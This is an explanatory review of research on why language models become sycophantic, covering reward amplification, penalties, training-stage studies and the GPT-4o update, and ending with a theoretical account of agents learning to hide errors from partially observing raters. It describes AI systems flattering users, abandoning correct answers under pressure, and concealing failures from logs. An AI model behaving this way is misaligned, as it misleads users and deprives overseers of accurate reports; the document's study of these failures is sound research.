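In their mathematics, Shapira and colleagues assume that developers have unlimited comparisons, that the reward model can give any response any score, and that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, developers fit a neural network to a finite dataset and optimise against it imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues accept that the resulting errors could alter the effects they predict, but regard the amplification as a basic mechanism that operates despite those errors.

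The claim about mixed pairs depends heavily on one of these assumptions, that a reward model can score every response to every prompt independently. If it can, comparisons about cooking have no effect on how it scores answers about muscle. But a neural network generalises from one prompt to another. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that such generalisation can produce sycophancy without any biased mixed pairs.

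Researchers studied OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, at successive stages of its training. It abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons in the training data involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded the model for giving in. In about half the data, the developers had paired a large model's response, which they marked as preferred, with a small model's response. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

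OLMo had apparently learned the large model's tendency to give in from differences between responses that were unrelated to giving in. The covariance formula is still consistent with this result, because direct preference optimisation defines a response's reward by how much its probability has risen. If OLMo gives in more often, its implied reward must favour giving in. But the comparisons did not create that reward in the way the mixed-pair theorem describes, so a developer who found no flattering responses in the data could not conclude that training was safe.

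### A penalty for agreement

If agreement rises because it scores too high, developers can subtract something from its score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. It subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from every agreeing response:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections)

The weights are again exp(β × reward), and no penalty is needed if the formula gives a negative result. In the original muscle example, λ = (1/5) × ln(2.72) = 0.2, which equals the reward gap. This penalty lowers the score of agreeing responses to that of the corrections, so agreement stays at 30%. In the version with absurd responses, the reward gap is negative, but the penalty at β = 5 is still 0.18 because it depends on the weights, not the average score.

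Among models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty does not change the relative frequencies of responses within each group, so training can still favour clear corrections over confusing ones. But it does not reduce agreement below its starting level, so a developer who considers 30% too high would need a larger penalty.

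Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This keeps agreement at its starting level on average, but allows it to rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not train a model with either version, but cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and told it that the user liked or disliked each one. Selecting the best of up to 32 responses by the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting by the penalised reward made it depend less. They set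 the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb, so the experiment supports the general approach but not the formula for λ.

All of this requires a detector that can tell whether a prompt contains a false belief and whether a response endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse one through its emphasis, so any detector will make mistakes, and optimisation will exploit them. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing responses about muscle, perhaps because they are subtle. With a penalty of 0.2, agreement is still only 33% at β = 5, but it reaches 73% at β = 20, and the detector misses most of it. A larger penalty would not solve this, since it doesn't apply to undetected responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem with rewards based on written rubrics, where even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two responses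 if the grader gives it a lower sycophancy score.

A detector may also fail to separate harmful agreement from useful agreement. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They could not reduce the model's preference for users' wrong answers without also reducing its preference for users' right answers, or accepting some other drawback. This is less encouraging than the result with poems, where there were no right answers for the change to affect.

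Even an accurate penalty could have side effects, because the pressure for high scores remains. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, which did not happen without the penalty. The experiment concerned length, so it doesn't show that a penalty on agreement would have the same effect, but it suggests that developers should check the trained model's responses for other changes as well as for reduced agreement.

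### Whether people reward agreement with themselves

The penalty leaves the raters' bias in place, and Shapira and colleagues think removing it at its source is often infeasible. They suggest two explanations for the bias. Raters may choose the agreeing response because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong. Or raters may share the user's mistake and choose the response that matches their own belief.

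If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat will judge answers about it with that same belief, whereas a stranger might know better. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent people's ratings. They have not tested this, but researchers could do so by showing the same mixed pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers. If both groups favoured agreement equally, kindness would be the more likely explanation, and hiring independent raters would do little to reduce the bias.

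## How far human feedback causes the sycophancy seen in assistants

Raters' preference for agreement is only one possible source of the sycophancy seen in real assistants. A model could also learn to agree with people from internet text, sample answers, automatic tests or AI judges. To find out which of these sources contribute, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed. Some of the best-known findings come from studies in which they could not do this.

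### Early tests of model size and training

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's internal models with prompts in which a user states an opinion, for example on politics, and then asks a multiple-choice question about the same subject. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe these results as showing that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more sycophantic, and that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

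Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. They saw no clear reason for the increase with size, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion. Instruction tuning made the smallest PaLM model repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. This stage trains the model on sample answers, without comparisons between answers, so raters who preferred agreement cannot have caused the increase. Wei and colleagues suspect that the sample answers did not teach the model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions, so it learned to follow both.

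The tuned models also gave up answers they could otherwise get right. When asked about false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, all but the smallest model disagreed nearly every time, but the models tended to agree when a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor endorsed the sums. Wei and colleagues then trained the models further on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. The larger models rejected the false sums again, though the smallest began to accept all of them. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it on human preferences.

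Researchers disagree about whether models are sycophantic before any post-training. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a researcher writing as nostalgebraist could not reproduce this with OpenAI's base models in 2023. A base model may agree when a prompt resembles a friendly chat and disagree when it resembles an argument. The effect of model size is also in doubt. The same paper cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger models resisted users' views better, the opposite of the earlier trend. In that comparison, alignment training made models more sycophantic.

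### Five assistants and one reward model

Sharma and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with requests closer to ordinary use. They tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four tasks:

- **Feedback.** A user asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution. The assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
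- **Challenges.** A user answered the assistant with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answers.** A user proposed a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 resisted best.
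- **Repeated mistakes.** A user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake, although each could name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants were trained on human feedback, so the results fit the idea that feedback causes sycophancy. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparable assistant trained without human feedback, so the tests show only that the two occur together.

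Their analysis of raters' choices addresses the cause more directly. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, and the 23 features together predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%, so the features probably capture most of what a reward model would learn from these comparisons. The analysis is still correlational. If agreeable responses were also better in some way the features didn't measure, raters may have been rewarding that instead.

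Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters would choose an answer that was both agreeable and wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the endorsement 45% of the time.

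Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so even independent raters sometimes rewarded sycophancy. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by using a reward model to help pick each endorsement of a misconception from 4,096 attempts. The test shows that raters sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood when they cannot check it, but not how often they encounter one in ordinary training data.

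Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses gave in to suggested answers less often and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which they take as a sign that pretraining and instruction tuning contributed. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but it did not.

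The clearest causal evidence in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" comes from scoring the same responses in two ways. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions and selected the highest-scoring one. With Claude 2's reward model, the selected response was sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. With an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth, it was still sycophantic for about 25%, because the model rarely or never produced a truthful response to some misconceptions. The reward model's errors therefore accounted for the other 50 percentage points. Those errors may not all reflect human bias, since Anthropic had trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgements.

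### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its reward signals and released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

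In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its more detailed account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

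OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was not an independent check, because a model that gets thumbs-ups by agreeing with people may well please trial users the same way.

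*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The episode also fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that users' ratings of answers to their own prompts produce more sycophancy than independent ratings do, since the person who rates an answer in ChatGPT is usually the person who asked the question.

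But it cannot confirm the conjecture, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and said that each may have played a part. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports a version of the model trained with the thumbs signal alone. The second account also suggests that reward for pleasing people is not the whole problem, because another reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened that signal.

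### What raters chose in three datasets

If human feedback teaches models to agree, raters should prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three public datasets and found much less of it than the usual explanation implies. They used an AI grader to assess 41,783 exchanges in which the user made at least one claim, and checked whether the rater in each comparison chose the more agreeable response. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

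| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
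| Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets chose agreement more often when the user had made a valid factual claim, where agreement is the right response. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the margin for agreement was much smaller on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Only Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

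Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect ratings matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare responses from two models and may choose whichever they personally like. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, so its annotators may have thought more carefully about what a good answer should do. The importance of the user's claim didn't have a consistent effect either. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

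One reply is that even a small preference can have large effects under strong optimisation. The figures partly support this. Leaving out ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score difference of about 0.36, compared with 0.2 in the muscle example. If nothing else affected the scores, training at β = 5 would raise agreement from 30% to about 72%. With Community Alignment's figure of 52.5%, agreement would rise to about 41%. An overall margin of 8 or 10 points is therefore large enough to matter.

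But this reply depends on the margin applying where agreement is wrong. Optimisation also amplifies a preference for correction, so training on Community Alignment might make a model agree less with invalid moral claims, while training on Chatbot Arena might make it agree more. Raters may also have preferred the agreeable responses for other reasons, such as clearer writing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a different possibility. A model rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and then agree with invalid claims too. In that case, raters could cause sycophancy without ever choosing a sycophantic response. The researchers did not train a model on any of the three datasets, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this possibility. The results do weaken the claim that human raters generally prefer flattery to correction.

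The findings also depend heavily on the AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which judged both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. If it marked some false claims as valid, it would have counted sycophantic agreement as deserved and made the raters look better than they were. The overall margins had the same direction under two other AI graders, and Gemini's judgements matched those of five experts on 92.9% of 99 further examples. The researchers also did the work at Meta, which develops its own assistants and has an interest in whether the method or the raters are blamed. Independent replication would therefore be useful, though Meta has published the code. Most of Sharma's team, which produced the earlier evidence, also worked at a developer, Anthropic.

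### Changes at each stage of training

Comparing a model before and after each training stage shows how much that stage changed its sycophancy, without having to infer this from raters' choices. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) made this comparison for three model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and found that the final model was more sycophantic than the base model in all three. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase came before preference-based training, which left SmolLM3 unchanged and added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, instruction tuning added 8.0 points and direct preference optimisation added only 2.2. The last stage added the most, 11.7 points, and human preferences are unlikely to explain that increase because automatic tests supplied the reward.

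But the answer depends on how sycophancy is measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also counted how often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. By this measure, the base models were already highly sycophantic, and all three model families became less so after instruction tuning. In a test of social sycophancy, models offered emotional validation and indirect advice much more often after instruction tuning, but the base models already often accepted the user's framing. Some of the base models' responses were malformed, which makes comparisons with them less certain.

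Blank and colleagues, by contrast, found that OLMo 3's tendency to give in to pressure rose sharply during direct preference optimisation. They used a different test, so both results can be correct. To isolate what in that stage was responsible, they also trained OLMo only to imitate the preferred responses, without showing it the rejected ones, and sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Six methods that use the contrast between preferred and rejected responses all raised sycophancy at least as much as the original training had.

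This is experimental evidence that preference-based training can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that human raters contribute to it, because the labels in those comparisons recorded which model had written each response.

### Training for warmth and training with AI judges

Developers also shape an assistant's personality deliberately, and this can make it more sycophantic even without human raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer versions. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The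 difference grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

When users stated a wrong belief with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Only about four of those points reflect extra sycophancy. The rest reflect a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any retraining would have had this effect. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

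The experiment shows that training for warmth can increase sycophancy, but not why. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as a sign of warmth, so the training examples may have contained some of the behaviour that the tests later measured. They suggest that models may learn to put harmony before honesty from conversations between people, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. All five models had already gone through post-training, so warmth training could have strengthened an association that earlier human feedback had created.

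The wording of an AI judge's instructions can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also used a second set of rules that favoured its opposite, then trained a small Llama model with each set.

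After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This gap of 2.95 percentage points had grown throughout training, from 0.34 points after ten steps. A model trained under neutral rules scored 37.9%, so emphasising the values added about two points. The researchers had picked these values to find an effect; among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant rules can make a model more sycophantic, but not that they often do.

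### Profiles, memory and repeated pressure

Giving an assistant information about the user can make it more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked 14 models the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. A matching profile placed directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

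Other conditions show that the extra text was not the cause. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Long conversations that revealed something about a person increased it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when that person was not the one asking. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. All the people in the experiment were fictional, and the researchers had written the questions to invite agreement, so real users with sparse or inaccurate profiles may see a different effect. OpenAI similarly reported that memory made GPT-4o more sycophantic in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

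The profile effect (6.97 points) is larger than the effect of the AI judges' rules (2.95 points), but the two figures can't be used to rank the causes. The first is the difference between the same model with and without a profile, while the second is the difference between models trained briefly under opposite rules. The profile effect also doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, since training may have made the models so responsive to information about the user.

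Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, could face repeated pushback as people comment on their work. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, and openly contradicting the model changed 15% to 34%. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points after a contradiction.

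This is weak evidence about agents because the models used no tools and did no extended work. The experiment mainly repeats Sharma's challenge test with newer models and a task on which the weakest scored little better than chance. Jittham measures amplification by how much more often a model calls reviews genuine, but the models often answered "fake" at first, and the user always argued for the opposite answer. The reported results are also inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have reduced accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported loss. The experiment supports the conclusion that models often give way when a user contradicts them, but whether working as an agent makes sycophancy worse remains largely untested.

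### Causes shown by experiment and by correlation

Shapira and colleagues say the evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is mostly observational and often doesn't make it possible to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. Several other causes now have stronger experimental support than raters' bias does.

| Possible cause | Kind of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
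| Raters' preference for agreement | Correlation | Whether removing it would make the trained model less sycophantic |
| Errors in a reward model | Experiment with the same responses and different scorers | How many of the errors come from human raters |
| Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o | One episode with several simultaneous changes | Which change mattered most |
| Contrast between preferred and rejected responses | Experiment | Whether human labels have the same effect as labels based on model size |
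| Instruction tuning | Before-and-after comparisons, with mixed results | Which sample answers are responsible |
| Training for warmth | Experiment with a cold-style control | Whether earlier human feedback prepared the effect |
| AI judges' scoring rules | Experiment on one small model | How common harmful rules are in practice |
| User profiles | Experiment on 14 models | How large the effect is with real users |

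Researchers could test the effect of the raters' bias directly by training the same starting model twice on human comparisons, once with the original comparisons and once with less weight on those in which a rater preferred agreement with a false claim. If the second model were clearly less sycophantic, the difference would measure how much the raters' bias had contributed. Blank and colleagues came close to this test by reversing OLMo's labels, but those labels did not come from human raters.

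## Why raters who see only part of the work reward concealment

Raters can teach a model to mislead them even if they have no preference for agreement, as when they reward an agent for leaving errors out of its log. Lang and colleagues model this mathematically and prove that when training on ratings from people who see only part of the work selects the wrong behaviour, the agent makes its work look better than it is, performs worse in order to make its good work visible, or does both.

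### True return and apparent return

In the model, the agent knows the complete state of its environment at every step, while the rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. Different runs can produce the same log, so the rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced it. The rater then compares logs by the expected value of those runs.

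The true return of a run is the total reward the rater would give it if they knew everything that had happened. The apparent return is the average true return of the runs the rater considers possible, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose a rater sees a log and thinks there is a 75% chance that the run was worth 1 and a 25% chance that it was worth −5. The apparent return is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, whichever run took place. If the good run took place, the rater underestimates it by 1.5. If the bad one did, the rater overestimates it by 4.5. In general:

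overestimation error = apparent return − true return, or zero if that is negative

underestimation error = true return − apparent return, or zero if that is negative

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The same policy can lead to different runs by chance, so Lang and colleagues compare policies by their average returns and average errors.

Standard preference-based training treats a rater's choice between two logs as a choice between two complete runs, even though the rater sees only the logs. The fitted scores are therefore apparent returns, which measure how good the work looks to the rater, and the agent learns to maximise them. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

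Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a truly optimal policy:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The agent's policy has a higher average overestimation error than the optimal one, and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification.** The agent's policy has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal one, but a lower true return.

Overjustification is a failure even though it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail, when 15 minutes would have been enough to explain it. The advisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

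### Why a wrong choice must involve one of the two failures

The theorem has three conditions. Observations must be deterministic, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation. Training must select a policy that is not truly optimal. The truly optimal policy used for comparison must look worse than the selected one, so that training would reject it. Under these conditions, the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

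Suppose the optimal policy has a true return of 10 but an apparent return of 8, while the selected policy has a true return of 7 but an apparent return of 9. The rater underestimates the optimal policy by 2 and overestimates the selected one by 2, so apparent return minus true return is 4 higher for the selected policy. This difference is always higher for a policy that is worse but looks better. Because it equals the policy's average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error, the selected policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since the policy also looks better, and a lower underestimation error meets the definition of overjustification, since the policy is also worse.

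Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. The selected policy must gain at least as much from the rater's errors as it loses in true return. In the example, it gains 4 and loses 3.

The first condition ensures that standard training recovers the apparent returns exactly, but it still allows two different states to produce the same line in the log. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and an agent that fully maximises the fitted scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep the agent closer to its earlier behaviour, honest or not. The rater in the model calculates expected values correctly and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic but generous, and expect the problems to be at least as bad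 in practice.

The theorem doesn't establish how often training selects a wrong policy. An overestimate doesn't prove that training has selected one either, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the selected action looks better than it is but is still the best one available.

### How suspicious a rater has to be

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation reduces the reward by 5 if the error appears in the log and by 5 + r if the agent hides it, where r measures how much the rater dislikes the hiding itself. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try while redirecting error messages away from the log. A successful installation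 appears in the log either way.

If the log reports the drivers and then nothing, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The silent log then has an apparent return of:

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding errors changes the log only when the installation fails, so the agent gains from it whenever the silent log looks better than the visible failure:

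1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent does better by reporting failures honestly only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With r = 5 the threshold is 50%, and it drops to 10% only at r = 45, when the rater minds a hidden failure ten times as much as a visible one. The threshold is high for small r because silence could also mean that the agent never tried, which looks much better to the rater than an admitted failure. When failures are rarer, the agent gains less by hiding them, but the threshold stays the same because it doesn't depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

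The table gives the returns for r = 1 when the rater suspects a hidden failure 50% or 90% of the time.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after the drivers | True return | Apparent return, h = 50% | Apparent return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
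| 10% | Install with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, normal logging is actually the best policy. The less suspicious rater still teaches the agent to hide errors, because hiding them appears to be worth 4.5, while the more suspicious rater makes normal logging look best. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with many combinations of h and r, and the agents switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the formula predicts.

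### When scepticism produces needless work

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, attempting it lowers the expected reward, and the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves no CUDA output in the log, and a suspicious rater concludes that the agent is probably hiding a failure. At a 10% chance of success, the rater with h = 90% values stopping at −4.4 and an openly logged attempt at −2.5. The agent therefore learns overjustification: it attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten because the visible error proves that it isn't hiding one.

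The less suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then tries the installation and hides the error. No value of h makes stopping look best, because an agent that hides errors leaves either the same silent log as one that stops or a log that shows a success. Hiding therefore looks better whenever success is possible.

Overjustification can also mean giving unwanted detail. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors here, so the log looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. A verbose setting also records the success, but fills the log with output the rater would rather not read. Suppose NumPy is worth 5, a visible failure subtracts 1, verbose output from a successful installation subtracts 1, and the installation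 succeeds half the time. Leaving aside the value of Python, the true expected value is then 2 for trying the installation with normal logging, 1.5 for trying it with verbose logging, and 0 for skipping NumPy.

If the rater thinks silence means success with probability d, skipping NumPy appears to be worth 5d, and verbose logging appears to be worth its true value of 1.5. Below d = 0.3, the rater is too sceptical of silence, and the agent learns to produce the long log. Above 0.3, the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for an installation it never attempted. It never learns to use normal logging, because skipping produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error. The simulated agents mostly matched these predictions, but in four settings they used verbose logging when the theory predicted they would skip the installation.

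Making the rater more or less suspicious in this example only replaces one failure with the other. Adding a line to the log to confirm success would work better, because it takes almost no effort and lets the rater tell a quiet success from no attempt.

### Why the agent needs no intent

None of this requires an intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on Park and colleagues' broad definition of deception, which does not require intent. The agents that Lang and colleagues simulated were not language models. A program fitted a reward to each of seven states from the rater's choices, and a standard algorithm then calculated which actions led to the highest total reward. Those actions hid errors because doing so led to higher fitted rewards, and nothing in the calculation represented a rater or a false belief.

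The same process can even lead an AI to hide bad luck. In another example, chance decides whether a run starts in a good or a bad state. When the start is bad enough, training favours an action that leaves the rater unsure how the run began, even though a different action would have earned more true reward.

The rater cannot always prevent this problem by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that can aim for outcome A, B or C. C is best, but the rater cannot tell it from B. If the rater favours the appearance that B and C share, the agent learns to choose B, because B always produces that appearance, while an attempt at C sometimes ends in A. If the rater favours A, the agent learns to choose A, so neither preference leads it to C.

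The problem disappears for an ideal rater who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If an agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, this rater knows that a log showing nothing after the driver installation means a hidden failure, so h is 1. In the table's first case, the apparent return of hiding then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. For an agent that always stops after the drivers, the same rater sets h to 0 and correctly values its policy at 1. The rater may still misjudge single runs, but the errors cancel out on average. They could even calculate the policy's expected return without looking at a log.

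Real raters cannot do this, because the meaning of silence changes as training changes the agent. Suppose the starting model rarely hides errors and raters reasonably set h at 10%. The reward model learns this assumption from their comparisons. Training against it can then produce an agent that hides every error, while the reward model still scores silence as if hiding were rare.

### Modelling what the rater can see

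Training rewards concealment partly because it assumes that raters see everything. If developers knew what a rater saw and believed, they could look for a reward function that explains the rater's choices given those beliefs. A good rating for a silent log would then count as approval of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this method with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, and it found the best policy in three of four cases.

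| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Logs a likely failure | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Normal logging | Normal logging |
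| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Unlimited comparisons would not fix the failure in the first case. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirected its error messages, so raters cannot tell the two outcomes apart. Their choices depend only on the average value of the two, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose both outcomes are actually worth 10 and the rater considers them equally likely. A reward function that gives 20 to success with errors redirected and 0 to success with normal logging predicts the same choices as the true values, but an agent trained on it would redirect its errors every time.

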